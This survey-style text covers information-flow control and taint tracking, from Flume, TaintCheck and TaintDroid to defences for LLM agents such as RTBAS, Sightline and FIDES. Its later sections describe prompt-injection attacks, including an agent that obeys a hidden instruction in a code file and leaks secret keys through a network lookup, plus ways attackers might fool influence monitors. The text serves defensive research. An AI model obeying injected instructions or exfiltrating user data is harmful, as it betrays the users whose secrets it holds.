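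Krohn and Tromer later proved noninterference for a mathematical model of Flume in which the kernel part of each process follows fixed rules and the application part may do anything. They proved that, with high probability, processes that carry a tag and have no right to remove it can't affect what processes with empty labels see. They had to extend the usual definition of noninterference slightly to allow for programs that declassify data.

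The proof establishes that Flume's basic rules don't have a wide leak built into them, unlike the rules of a system with floating labels. It doesn't show that Flume's actual code follows the model, and the model leaves out the processor, memory, disk and network, all of which can carry covert channels. Krohn and colleagues acknowledged one such channel in Flume, where a process signals by filling up the disk.

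### What explicit labels ask of programmers

A programmer using explicit labels has to know which private data a process will need before it reads any. In Flume, a process can't create a file in a public directory after it has added a secrecy tag, because the file's name could reveal private information. It has to either create empty, labeled files before adding the tag and fill them in after reading the data, or use special directories that Flume provides for labeled files. A process with a file open may also be unable to add a tag or give up a capability, and Flume treats files as open until the process ends.

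Communication between processes also becomes less reliable. If the process receiving data through a pipe has more secrecy tags than the sender, Flume can't notify the sender when the receiver stops reading, so it discards any data that doesn't fit in its buffer. Bell-LaPadula systems had the same problem when a Low program sent data to a High one.

HiStar's login system shows how much work a small feature can take. The login program has to get the user's password checked without revealing it to the service that checks it, and the service has to withhold the user's privileges from the login program until the password is right. HiStar therefore runs the check under a label that lets out only whether the password was correct. The service takes 233 lines of code. But the two programs also need a shared counter to limit the number of guesses, and neither can rely on the other to create it. Creating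 the counter safely took another 400 lines.

### Why they remained prototypes

Letting applications create their own labels reduced label creep. Each user's data stays separate because each user's work runs in its own process, and no central officer has to define a label for each user. This works well for serving web pages, scanning for viruses and other tasks that mostly use one person's data and return the output to that person.

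Application-created labels work less well for features that combine everybody's data. The Flume version of MoinMoin lacked a search index, a page-visit counter and support for multiple languages, because these features write to shared files and Flume treated those writes as attempts to leak data. Krohn and colleagues said they could restore each feature with a specialised declassifier, but ran out of time. A declassifier for the visit counter might be simple, but a search index contains words from every private page, so the programmer would have to decide what each user's search results may reveal.

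Each system also had practical drawbacks. Asbestos's networking software performed badly under load. HiStar had no system-wide backups or access lists, and its developers had no experience running it in production. Flume fixed much of the compatibility problem but was slow. Better engineering could have removed many of these faults, but programmers would still have had to divide their applications into trusted and untrusted parts and decide what the trusted parts could release.

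The researchers recognised that difficulty of use was an obstacle. Myers and Liskov wrote in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* in 2000 that information-flow control had been "difficult to put into practice". Liskov later led work on Aeolus, another system for tracking who may see users' data in large web applications. She told R&D World that it should be much easier to use than its predecessors, so professional programmers would be more likely to adopt it.

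## What does tracking data inside a running program cost and miss?

Asbestos, HiStar and Flume label whole processes or threads, so a process that has read Alice's private page puts her tag on everything it writes, even unrelated text. A taint tracker inside the process labels individual values instead, so the program can read Alice's page and still send out data that didn't come from it. The tracker also updates the labels itself while an ordinary program runs, so programmers don't have to divide their applications into trusted and untrusted parts.

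### Sources, rules and sinks

The designer of a tracker has to decide which inputs get a label (the sources), how labels pass from one value to another (the propagation rules), and where to check them (the sinks). Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *TaintDroid*, describe a tracker for Android phones that labels each variable in an app. Write τ(a) for the set of labels on variable *a*. The main rules are:

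If a := 7 or any other constant, then τ(a) = ∅.

If a := b, then τ(a) = τ(b).

If a := b + c, or any other operation on *b* and *c*, then τ(a) = τ(b) ∪ τ(c).

The third rule is a join. Here is a five-line app that reads the user's location and phone number:

```
place := read_location()
phone := read_phone_number()
report := place + phone
place := ""
send(report)
```

| After line | place | phone | report |
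|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {location} | ∅ | ∅ |
| 2 | {location} | {number} | ∅ |
| 3 | {location} | {number} | {location, number} |
| 4 | ∅ | {number} | {location, number} |
| 5 | ∅ | {number} | {location, number}: the tracker reports both |

Line 3 joins the two texts, so the report gets both labels. Line 4 replaces the location with an empty text, which removes the label from *place* but not from the report. If the last line sent *place* instead, the tracker would not flag anything. A process-level label would still include both labels, because the process has read both texts.

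To save memory, TaintDroid keeps only one set of labels for each array. If a program stores a harmless number and the user's location in the same array, the number has a location label when the program reads it back. Marking data that the source didn't influence is called overtainting.

### Perl's taint mode

The programming language Perl has a built-in tracker called taint mode, which marks data from outside the program, such as command-line arguments, environment variables and file contents. If the program tries to use marked data in a shell command, or as the name of a file to delete, Perl stops it. This protects a website from a visitor who types a shell command into a name field.

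But the website may have a good reason to use the visitor's name in a file name, so its programmer needs a way to remove the mark. In Perl, a pattern match does this:

```
if ($name =~ /^([a-z]+)$/) { $file = $1; }
```

The pattern accepts only names made of lower-case letters, and the round brackets capture the matched text. Perl normally treats captured text as clean without checking the pattern. This is endorsement by convention, because it relies on the programmer to write a pattern that checks the text. The pattern `(.*)`, which accepts any line of text, also removes the mark.

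In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues listed Perl's taint mode among the tools that people had successfully applied to real software. They noted that such tools track only explicit flows, while compilers that enforce noninterference had been little used in practice.

### TaintCheck: detecting attacks on existing programs

*Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits* (Newsome and Song, 2005) presented TaintCheck, which tracks taint in compiled programs without needing their source code. Newsome and Song wanted to detect worms such as CodeRed and Slammer, which exploit bugs in common software and could take over hundreds of thousands of computers within hours or minutes.

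Many of these attacks overflow a buffer to overwrite a return address, which determines where the program continues after a function ends. The program then jumps to an address the attacker chose. Normal programs rarely take such an address from the network, so TaintCheck marks all network data as tainted, applies the rules for copying and arithmetic to every instruction, and raises an alarm if the program is about to jump to a tainted address. It also checks format strings, which are templates for printing text, because attackers can abuse them to read or overwrite memory.

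TaintCheck runs the program inside Valgrind, an emulator that translates machine code block by block, and adds its own instructions to each block. For every byte of the program's memory, TaintCheck keeps four extra bytes, which are either empty or point to a record of where the data came from. After an alarm, it can follow these records back to the network message that caused the alarm.

The rules need special cases. Programs often set a register to zero by taking the exclusive-or of the register with itself, which gives zero whatever the register contained. The general rule for arithmetic would leave this zero tainted, so TaintCheck recognises the instruction and clears the label. It doesn't recognise longer sequences that always give the same result, so it overtaints their results.

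TaintCheck detected every attack that Newsome and Song tried, including exploits for three real servers. With its default settings, it gave no false alarms on the programs they tested, even when they replayed 158,855 queries to a name server at Princeton University. When they also marked typed input and most files as tainted, two programs set off false alarms, because each apparently used data from its own configuration file to calculate a jump address.

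This is a much better record than most label systems have, and the narrow choice of sinks explains much of it. Newsome and Song considered raising an alarm when tainted data affects a branch or the address of data that the program reads or writes, but decided against it because normal programs do these things all the time. A program can still cause a false alarm if it checks tainted data and then safely uses it as a jump address. They suggested either ignoring the alarm at that point or clearing the label right after the check. They considered clearing the label safer, because the data becomes tainted again if an attacker later overwrites it.

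The slowdown was severe:

| Task | Normally | With TaintCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Compress 15 megabytes of source code | 8.2 s | 305 s |
| Start a small server and answer one request | 0.022 s | about 0.8 s |
| Serve a 1-kilobyte web page | about 1 ms | about 25 ms |

TaintCheck's emulator alone made compression 3.1 times slower, and tracking multiplied that by about 12, for a total slowdown of 37 times. An early optimisation reduced the total to 24 times. The slowdown was smaller for large web pages, because the server spent more of its time waiting for the network. Newsome and Song suggested running TaintCheck on only a small fraction of requests. That could be enough to detect a new worm early, and other machines could then block it with a faster filter.

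### TaintDroid: what apps do with private data

When a phone user lets an app read her location, she can't tell whether the app will send it to a weather service or to an advertiser. TaintDroid labels data from private sources, including the location, camera, microphone, address book and phone number, and checks for those labels when an app sends data over the network. It logs what left the phone, which app sent it and where it went. It doesn't block anything, so a wrong label produces a misleading log entry but doesn't break the app.

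Android apps at that time ran in an interpreter, a program that executes an app's instructions and keeps track of its variables. Enck and colleagues modified the interpreter to store a label next to each variable, which is much faster than emulating a processor. Each label has 32 bits, one for each of up to 32 kinds of private data. Each file and each message between apps has a single label for all its contents.

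Some system functions run outside the interpreter, where TaintDroid can't track individual instructions. For many of these functions, it gives the result the labels of all the inputs. It doesn't let apps load their own code that runs outside the interpreter, because that code could bypass the tracker. About 5 percent of popular free apps included such code in mid-2010, so TaintDroid reduced compatibility as well as speed.

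On a processor benchmark, TaintDroid was 14 percent slower than ordinary Android and used 4.4 percent more memory. Sending messages between apps took 27 percent longer. The effect on everyday tasks was mostly small:

| Task | Android | TaintDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Load an app | 63 ms | 65 ms |
| Read an address book entry | 101 ms | 119 ms |
| Set up a phone call | 96 ms | 106 ms |
| Take a picture | 1,718 ms | 2,216 ms |

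In May 2010, Enck and colleagues used TaintDroid to study 30 popular apps, chosen at random from 358 that asked for access to the internet and to the location, camera or microphone. They tried each app's features by hand, for a little over 100 minutes in total. The apps opened 1,130 network connections in that time, and TaintDroid flagged 105 of them.

The researchers judged 37 of the flagged connections clearly legitimate, because they came from Google's map service, which needs the user's location to download the right map. The other 68 were potential misuses of private data by 20 of the apps. Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, in some cases even when they showed no advertisement. Seven sent the phone's unique identifier to their own servers without mentioning this in a licence agreement. Two sent the phone number and SIM card details, and one did so every time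 the phone started. The journal version, *TaintDroid* (2014), mentions a second study in 2012 that found potential misuse in a similar fraction of apps.

Android's permissions couldn't have revealed any of this, since users had already granted the apps access to both the data and the internet. But TaintDroid couldn't distinguish a map request from an advertiser's request. The researchers used the server's name, the app's licence agreement and what the user had just asked the app to do to tell them apart.

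### Labels that spread too far

Enck and colleagues found no false positives among the flagged connections, but before the study they had stopped tracking one source, the phone's subscriber number. That number begins with codes for the country and the mobile network, which Android uses as settings when it sends other data. Because a message has only one label, the codes tainted everything else in it. Apps then copied the taint into further messages, until it had spread through much of the phone's data.

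Giving each value in a message its own label would reduce this, but it would make messages slower. Without extra checks in TaintDroid, a dishonest app could also remove labels by unpacking a message differently from how the sender packed it, for example by reading a row of numbers as text.

Table lookups cause a similar difficulty. To convert a letter to upper case, a program may use the letter as a position in a table and copy out the character it finds there. That character comes from the program's own table, so under the copying rule it has no label. TaintCheck misses flows of this kind. Newsome and Song give the example of Microsoft's web server IIS, which converted incoming text to another character set with a table and so, by accident, removed the taint. This is undertainting, which means failing to mark data that the source did influence. TaintDroid avoids it with another rule:

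If a := b[i], then τ(a) = τ(b) ∪ τ(i).

In compiled programs, the equivalent is pointer tainting. A pointer holds the address of other data, and under this rule anything the program reads through a tainted pointer becomes tainted. Suppose a program uses a customer number from a network message to find the customer's record. Every field it reads from that record becomes tainted. If one field is a pointer to the customer's orders, the orders also become tainted when the program reads them, although neither the record nor the orders came from the network.

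The problem gets much worse if the stack pointer is tainted by mistake. This register holds the address of the running function's working data, so a program uses it constantly, and Enck and colleagues warn that tainting it can cause a "taint explosion". Their own tracker is less exposed because the interpreter distinguishes pointers from ordinary numbers.

Researchers disagreed about whether pointer tainting was worth using. In 2009, Slowinska and Bos argued that it had serious, inherent problems with both false positives and false negatives. A rebuttal, *Tainting is not pointless* (2010), accused them of confusing two uses of the technique, and argued that many of their objections apply to analysing suspected malware but not to protecting programs from memory corruption. Slowinska and Bos replied with *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless* (2010).

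The distinction between the two uses is reasonable, because stray labels affect them differently. An analyst looking for software that records keystrokes may treat any tainted data in a suspicious program as evidence, so a stray label can make a harmless program look malicious. A tracker that guards against memory corruption checks labels only at certain dangerous operations, which most stray labels never reach. If a stray label does reach one, the tracker may stop a server that is not under attack.

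### Warnings from implicit flows

King and colleagues measured how many warnings were false when a tool followed implicit flows as well as explicit ones. They used JLift, which checks Java source code without running it, on three login methods from an SSH server and three cryptographic functions. They labeled passwords and keys as secret and outputs as public. Then they checked the warnings by hand and counted one as false if the program could never take the path it described.

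| Kind of flow | Warnings | False |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit | 870 | 725 (83 percent) |

Most of the implicit warnings concerned errors that would stop the program, such as reading past the end of an array. If a program reaches a line only when a password is correct, a crash at that line would reveal that the password was correct. JLift therefore has to warn about the line unless it can prove that a crash is impossible, and it often lacks enough information about the program to do so. Five types of error accounted for 757 warnings, of which 706 were false, compared with 14 of the 46 warnings about ordinary conditions.

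In one function that prepares encryption keys, JLift flagged nearly every line. King and colleagues could rule out all the errors there, but only by working out the contents of several tables and the possible range of each variable. Programmers who write in Jif, the labeled version of Java on which JLift is based, face the same problem in getting their code to compile. The voting system Civitas had about 13,000 lines of Jif and 568 empty error handlers, which do nothing except satisfy the compiler. In 429 of them, the programmers had named the error "imposs", short for impossible.

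The 145 true warnings were violations of noninterference, but most were technical. One reported that the length of an encrypted message depends on the length of the original. Some login methods revealed whether a username was valid, but only after the user had given the right password. King and colleagues didn't rank the true warnings by severity, so the experiment doesn't measure how much security a programmer would gain by reviewing all 870 warnings.

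The 83 percent figure also doesn't carry over directly to trackers such as TaintDroid, which follow a program as it runs and so encounter only the crashes that happen. To catch implicit flows, though, such a tracker would have to label everything a program assigns after branching on private data. TaintDroid's interpreter has no record of where a branch ends, so Enck and colleagues would have needed to analyse each app's code to find out. They left implicit flows out because they expected false positives and a large slowdown.

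### Programs written to avoid tracking

A programmer can evade a tracker that follows only explicit flows by replacing a copy with a series of choices, as in the loop that counted up to a salary. In Newsome and Song's version, the code sets *y* to 0 if *x* is 0, to 1 if *x* is 1, and so on. Adding sources or sinks doesn't fix this, because each step follows the rules.

How much this matters depends on who wrote the program. TaintCheck protects benign programs from malicious input. The attacker controls the input but not the code, so he can exploit such a gap only if the program already contains one, as IIS did with its table. TaintDroid tracks data in apps that may themselves be malicious, and an app's developer can write as many of these gaps as he likes. Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious app can evade TaintDroid this way, but they argue that doing so is itself a sign of bad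 intent, which other tools might detect by analysing the app's code. The 20 apps in their study were probably easy to catch because in 2010 their developers had little reason to hide from a tracker.

Data can also lose its label when it leaves the area a tracker covers. By default, TaintCheck labels only data that arrives directly from the network. Newsome and Song mention a news server that wrote incoming data to a file and then read it back, which made the data look trusted. TaintDroid keeps labels on files, but private data that an app sends to a server and later gets back returns without its label.

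### Labels on values or on processes

TaintDroid flagged about 9 percent of the connections in the study. With only one label per app, it would have had to flag every connection an app made after first reading the user's location, even one that only downloaded a picture. Users would learn little more from that many warnings than from the apps' permissions, and blocking those connections would make many apps useless.

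However, one label per process also covers implicit flows inside the process. An app could not avoid the location label by turning the user's location into a series of choices, because everything it sent would have that label anyway. Flume and HiStar also check only what goes in and out of a process, so they don't need a correct rule for every instruction. Trackers for ordinary PC processors do, and some have lost taint because their designers mishandled a few complicated instructions.

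Finer labels don't necessarily make a program slower. TaintDroid's slowdown was 14 percent, compared with 43 percent for Flume on the wiki, although the tests were very different. TaintCheck was far slower than either because it emulated the processor. TaintDroid was fast because Android already ran apps in an interpreter, so it could add labels to variables that the interpreter was tracking anyway.

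## Why is taint hard to track through a language model?

TaintDroid can follow data through an app because it has a rule for each kind of instruction. Nobody can write such rules for a language model. Programmers write the code around the model, but *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no code describes which parts of the prompt the model uses for a given answer.

Applying TaintDroid's rules to the arithmetic inside the model doesn't help either. Most language models are transformers, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and generate an answer one token at a time. For each new token, an operation called attention computes a weighted sum of information from all earlier tokens. In a standard attention layer, the weights can be tiny but never zero, so every token in the context contributes to the sum, and the rule for sums gives the result every label in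 the context.

A system that must not miss any flow therefore has to give each output the join of all the labels in the context. For a context made up of pieces c₁ to cₙ, this means

label(output) = label(c₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(cₙ)

### One email and everything after it

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a conference's date in an email from the organisers, and then send her manager the agenda from her own notes.

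| Step | New text in the context | Label of the new text | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's instructions and the user's request | trusted | trusted |
| 2 | The model's call to search the mailbox | trusted | trusted |
| 3 | The organisers' email | untrusted | untrusted |
| 4 | The model's call to open the notes | untrusted | untrusted |
| 5 | The user's notes | untrusted | untrusted |
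| 6 | The model's call to send the agenda | untrusted | untrusted |

The user wrote the notes, but the model had already read the email when it chose which file to open, so the notes enter the context with the join of their own label and the call's label. At step 6, a policy against sending messages from an untrusted context blocks the agenda, although it contains nothing from the email and the user explicitly asked the agent to send it. The policy would have allowed the message if the agent had sent it before searching the mailbox.

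In the same way, a process in LOMAC lost the right to write to high-integrity files once it had read a low-integrity one. But a programmer usually knows what a program will read and can move the risky part into a separate process. An agent's model chooses the steps as it goes, and the context usually carries over to the user's next request, so an email the agent reads in the morning can stop it from sending a message in the afternoon. Clearing the context makes the agent trusted again, much as restarting a process did, but the agent loses everything it had found out, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*.

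### Label explosion

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) uses the older term "label creep" for this effect. For agents, "label explosion" is more accurate, because one document changes the label of everything the model produces after reading it.

Compilers and hybrid monitors avoid some unnecessary labels by examining a program's code. An agent has no fixed program to examine because, as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, the model in effect writes many programs as it works. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes keeping information from different sources separate inside a model as an unsolved research problem.

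It also links all eleven real attacks it analyses to a failure to control information flow. In one, Claude Code, a programming agent, followed an instruction hidden in a code file and read secret keys from a settings file. It then sent them to the attacker inside a network lookup, using a command that didn't need the user's approval. A secrecy label on the keys could have stopped this. But under the default rule, the label would also have blocked every later network request in the session, including one to download a harmless library.

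Xu and colleagues estimated how often the default rule is wrong for a single call to a model. They took 2,842 prompt templates from open-source programs, filled in the blanks with realistic values, and found that 12 to 14 percent of the values didn't affect the answer. The rule is probably wrong more often in an agent, because the agent's context fills up with results from earlier steps and one unnecessary label spreads to every later step. These figures are rough, because a language model generated many of the values and three others judged which ones affected the answer.

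### Leaving documents out and running the model again

If a system could identify which inputs influenced an output, it could drop the labels of the rest, but any estimate of this can be wrong. If the system deletes the inputs that seem irrelevant and runs the model again, a wrong estimate makes the answer worse, but the label stays correct because the new output can't contain anything from the deleted inputs. If the system instead keeps the original output and only removes labels from it, a wrong estimate lets tainted data through.

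Siddiqui and colleagues chose to run the model again. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from the full context.
2. For each less restrictive label, the system selects the documents which that label permits, and calculates how probable the original answer would be if the model had seen only those.
3. If the answer is still almost as probable, the label passes.
4. The system chooses a label that passed, runs the model again on the permitted documents alone, and returns the new answer with that label.

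They measure how well the documents support an answer by its perplexity. If the model gives the answer's *n* tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A label passes if leaving out the other documents raises the perplexity by no more than a tolerance, λ.

In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted search result gives 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives about 8 million. Suppose the model answers 8.4 million, with an average probability of 0.9 per token (strictly, the geometric mean). The perplexity is 1/0.9, or 1.11. If removing the untrusted result lowers the average to 0.8, the perplexity rises to 1.25. The increase of 0.14 is within the tolerance of 0.2 that the researchers used for agents, so the answer can be labelled trusted. If the figure had appeared only in the untrusted result, removing that result might have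 lowered the average to 0.3 and raised the perplexity to 3.33. That increase would have exceeded the tolerance, so the answer could not have been labelled trusted.

The returned answer depends only on documents that its label permits, even if a prompt injection misdirected the search. This also allows endorsement. If a trusted document contains the same information as an untrusted one, the system can regenerate the answer from the trusted document and label the answer trusted.

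The researchers tested the method with two sizes of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One test used 3,465 questions, each about a trusted and an untrusted news article, and 647 of the questions didn't need the untrusted article. Another used 40 handmade agent conversations, 20 of which didn't need the untrusted source.

| Test | Model size (parameters) | Correctly relaxed, out of labels that could be | Relaxed too far, out of all relaxed labels |
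|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7 billion | 57% | 23% |
| News articles | 70 billion | 39% | 19% |
| Agent conversations | 7 billion | 85% | 6% |
| Agent conversations | 70 billion | 95% | 10% |

In a harder test, each context had 14 documents with 14 different labels, so there were 16,384 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86 percent of 64 questions. Asking the model which documents it had used worked for 2 percent of questions with the smaller model and 13 percent with the larger one.

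These results are probably somewhat optimistic. In the news and 14-document tests, the system searched for documents that supported a reference answer rather than the model's own answer, which may be wrong. When the researchers used reference answers in the agent conversations too, the method made no mistakes. The agent figures also come from only 20 cases of each kind.

When the method relaxes a label too far, the user gets an answer based on too little information. In the agent conversations, leaving out a needed source reduced the answer's overlap with the reference answer by 0.31 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can also cause the opposite error by adding distracting text that prevents the system from relaxing the label.

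With only trusted and untrusted labels, the method needs one extra probability calculation and, if the label passes, one more answer. If every document has its own label, each additional document can double the number of calculations.

### RTBAS: screening each step

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea to agents that make many tool calls. Before each step, a screener estimates which parts of the history the model needs. The system joins the labels of those parts and blanks out everything the joined label doesn't permit. The model then produces the next tool call from what is left. If the policy forbids that call under the joined label, the system asks the user whether to allow it. The tool's result enters the history with the join of its own label and the call's label.

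In the conference example, the screener should find that sending the agenda requires the user's request and her notes, but not the email. The notes count as trusted only if the screener also excluded the email earlier, when the model opened them. The model then writes the message with the email blanked out, and the message can be sent without approval.

The researchers built two screeners. One asks a second language model which numbered parts of the history matter. The other has the agent write a throwaway draft of its next step from the full history, then uses a small open model to measure how strongly each part influenced the draft. This measurement combines attention weights with a calculation of how sensitive the output is to them. A small neural network then uses the results to decide whether each part matters, and it was right 81 percent of the time on test data.

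Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks with planted injections, in 629 combinations. RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy, although one possible injection escaped tracking because it was in text labeled as the user's own. Under attack, the agent completed about 1 percent fewer tasks with the model judge than with no defence, and 3 percent fewer with the attention screener. Without attacks, it completed 10 percent fewer with the judge and 7.4 percent fewer with the screener. The losses may be smaller under attack partly because injections also disrupt an undefended agent.

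The attention screener's network learned from 40 AgentDojo cases, so it may perform worse on unfamiliar tasks. But the test may also have understated performance, because it skipped forbidden calls instead of asking a user, who could have approved some of them.

For privacy, the researchers wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping. They compared RTBAS with asking before every tool call and with hiding all private data. Their error rates correspond to these numbers of tasks:

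| Method | Asked the user unnecessarily | Hid private data that the task needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 11 | 0 |
| Hide all private data | 0 | 19 |
| RTBAS, model judge | 3 | 4 |
| RTBAS, attention | 6 | 4 |

The screeners were less precise about which kinds of private data a call used. One identified the exact set for 57 percent of calls and the other for 70 percent. Assuming that every call used every kind would have been right for 57 percent.

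RTBAS roughly doubled the time and money spent on an average banking task. Without it, a task took 4.4 seconds and cost 1.5 cents. With the attention screener, it took 8.7 seconds and cost 2.8 cents, and with the model judge, it took 9.7 seconds and cost 3.2 cents. Zhong and colleagues argue that the method of Siddiqui and colleagues would need 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical set of four to six levels. That is a worst case, because if the levels can be ranked in a single order, the search needs at most about one check per level.

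Blanking out data protects the content of each output, but the excluded text can still influence the choice of what to blank out, because both systems base that choice on the full context. With two trust levels, an attacker's email can affect only whether the model sees all of the untrusted text or none of it. With secret data, an observer might learn something from whether the agent goes ahead or stops to ask. This is an implicit flow, similar to the one Krohn and Tromer found in floating labels.

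### NeuroTaint: predicting influence from a log

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines the log after an agent's run and reports which untrusted sources influenced sensitive tool calls. It doesn't block calls or rerun the agent.

NeuroTaint builds a graph of the agent's tool calls and saves labels along with anything the agent stores in long-term memory. If the agent saves part of a web page on Monday and uses it in a report on Thursday, the graph still links the report to the page.

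For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint first looks for content from the linked sources, using up to four tests:

- It looks for a random marker that it added to the source when the agent read it.
- It measures how much wording the source and the call have in common.
- It compares their meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
- It repeats the comparison for short sections of the source, because one malicious sentence has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.

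If these tests find nothing, NeuroTaint checks whether the source influenced the agent's choice of action. It shows a language model the history with the source replaced by something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks whether the agent would still have made the call. In one example, a web page told an agent to send its results to an outside address before running any code. The agent did so, though the results contained nothing from the page. However, the call also contained the attacker's address, so a comparison of wording might have found the page's influence without this check.

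The researchers wrote a benchmark of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows (93.5 percent recall) and raised about 16 false alarms (92.1 percent precision). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.93, compared with 0.52 for FIDES, the agent system of Costa and colleagues. FIDES is meant to enforce rules, and a system that must not miss a flow will raise more false alarms. The same team designed both NeuroTaint and the benchmark, and it labeled each scenario by the flow it was meant to contain, without testing what influenced the agent.

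The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds for each unit of execution, and each question about the agent's choice took 457 tokens. This overhead is low enough for routine investigation of logs. But a system that used NeuroTaint's verdicts to remove labels would have treated the 13 missed flows as harmless.

### What a weak signal proves

Xu and colleagues proved that several common measures of influence can't establish that an input had no effect. Attention comes closest, since small changes to an input can't affect the output if no later token attends to it at all. But a very small attention weight doesn't rule out influence, because the input's content helps determine that weight. They constructed an example in which an input gets a weight of about two billionths, but a different input in the same place would get almost all the attention and reverse the answer. They compare this to an implicit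 flow through a branch that a program didn't take.

Other methods measure how much a slight change to the input would alter the probability *p* of the output. This sensitivity shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, so it nearly disappears when the model is confident. If an email leads a model to output "reject" with 99.9 percent probability, the measured influence can be close to zero even though the email caused the outcome.

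Removing one input at a time fails when two inputs have the same content, because either one alone is enough to produce the answer. NeuroTaint's questions about single sources seem to have this weakness. The weakness is harmless in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, which returns only what the model produced from the remaining documents.

Because no single signal is conclusive, Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, learns from labeled examples which attention patterns indicate real use. It then sets a score threshold that limits how often it misses a flow. For a target miss rate of 1 percent and examples from 1,000 groups of programs, it takes one real flow from each group and uses the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. A new flow from similar programs then has at most about a 1 percent chance of scoring below the threshold.

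At this setting, Sightline removed 44 to 66 percent of the unnecessary labels in ordinary programs, depending on the model, while the researchers' own version of RTBAS's attention screener removed 15 to 29 percent. Sightline took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. With a target of 5 percent missed flows, it removed half of the unnecessary labels in logs from an agent under attack in AgentDojo. None of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack lost the label that would have blocked it.

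The limit on missed flows holds only on average, across cases that resemble the examples, and an attacker can look for inputs that don't. Zero failures in 34 attacks is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8 percent, and these attacks weren't designed to fool Sightline. It would be safer to use such a predictor in a system like RTBAS to decide what to blank out. Its mistakes would then hide useful information from the agent or cause unnecessary approval requests, but the labels would remain valid.

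Better tracking can't help when a task really depends on untrusted data. Under RTBAS, the agent completed only 22 percent of AgentDojo's Slack tasks with the model judge and 33 percent with the attention screener, less than half its average. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a website and act on what it finds. Similarly, if a user asks an agent to find a recipe online and buy the ingredients, the shopping list comes from a stranger's web page, so the purchase is correctly labeled untrusted.

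## How can an agent use untrusted data without losing its power to act?

An agent that buys the ingredients for an online recipe needs the shopping list, but the model that decides what to do doesn't have to read it. It could use a second model to extract the list, then pass the list to the shop without seeing it. HiStar similarly put its virus scanner in a separate compartment with no network access.

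### The dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an agent's work between two language models, which can be copies of the same model. One, the planner, takes instructions from the user and can call tools. The other, the quarantined model, reads emails, web pages and other text that might contain an injection, and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes data between them. It stores untrusted text in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.

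If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the work goes like this:

1. The planner asks the controller to fetch the email and call it $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The planner asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the text of the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The planner tells the controller to display $VAR2.
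6. The controller shows the summary to the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete everything in the mailbox. The quarantined model may follow it, but without tools it can only write a misleading summary. The planner could delete the emails, but it never sees the instruction. Willison allowed the planner to see the quarantined model's answer in only one case, when the model has to choose from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that the answer is one of them.

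Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes software more complicated, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner removes the protection. Attackers can also still target the user. A hijacked summary might persuade her to paste scrambled text containing her private data into an attacker's website. It might also include an image whose web address contains the data, so that displaying the image sends the data to the attacker. Willison would therefore allow links and images only from approved sites.

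His variables also have no labels to restrict what the controller does with their contents. If the user asks the agent to send a contract to the address given in an email, the quarantined model extracts an address and the controller sends the contract there, even if an attacker supplied the address.

### How FIDES hides data

FIDES, the agent system of Costa and colleagues, adds labels to this pattern. The planner's context has a label L, and each field of a tool's result has a label ℓ. Before the planner sees a result, FIDES applies a rule to every field:

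If ℓ ≤ L, add the field's text to the context.

Otherwise, store the text and its label in a new variable, and add only the variable's name.

Suppose a trusted context receives an email. Mail servers can authenticate the sender's address, and the user's own server sets the time, so a designer might trust those two fields:

| Field | Label | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|
| Time received | trusted | 9:14 |
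| Sender | trusted | priya@example.com |
| Subject | untrusted | #read_emails_0.subject |
| Body | untrusted | #read_emails_0.body |

The planner can still pick out the newest email or the ones from Priya. The context's label doesn't change, so the planner keeps its tools. If the context is already untrusted, hiding untrusted text would achieve nothing, so the rule leaves all of it visible.

The planner can then use a variable in three ways:

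- It can give the variable's name to a tool. FIDES expands the name just before the call, which means replacing it with the stored text and that text's label.
- It can ask the quarantined model a question about the contents. FIDES stores the answer in another variable, labeled with the join of the context's label and the labels of all the variables in the question.
- It can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to its own context. The context's label then rises to include theirs, so FIDES may refuse later calls.

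Expansion gives each part of a call its own label, whereas a simple agent that has read an untrusted email can make only untrusted calls. For example, a FIDES planner can make this call:

```
send_message(to = manager, message = #read_emails_0.body)
```

The user named the manager, and the planner chose the call without reading the email, so only the message is untrusted. A policy can require a trusted recipient and allow an untrusted message. This prevents the attack on the contract, because the recipient's address in that attack came from an email.

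### The check before each tool call

After expansion, ordinary code checks the call against a policy. The planner can propose a forbidden call but can't make it run. If the call passes, FIDES runs the tool and labels the result:

label(result) = label(call) ⊔ label(arguments) ⊔ label(data the tool reads)

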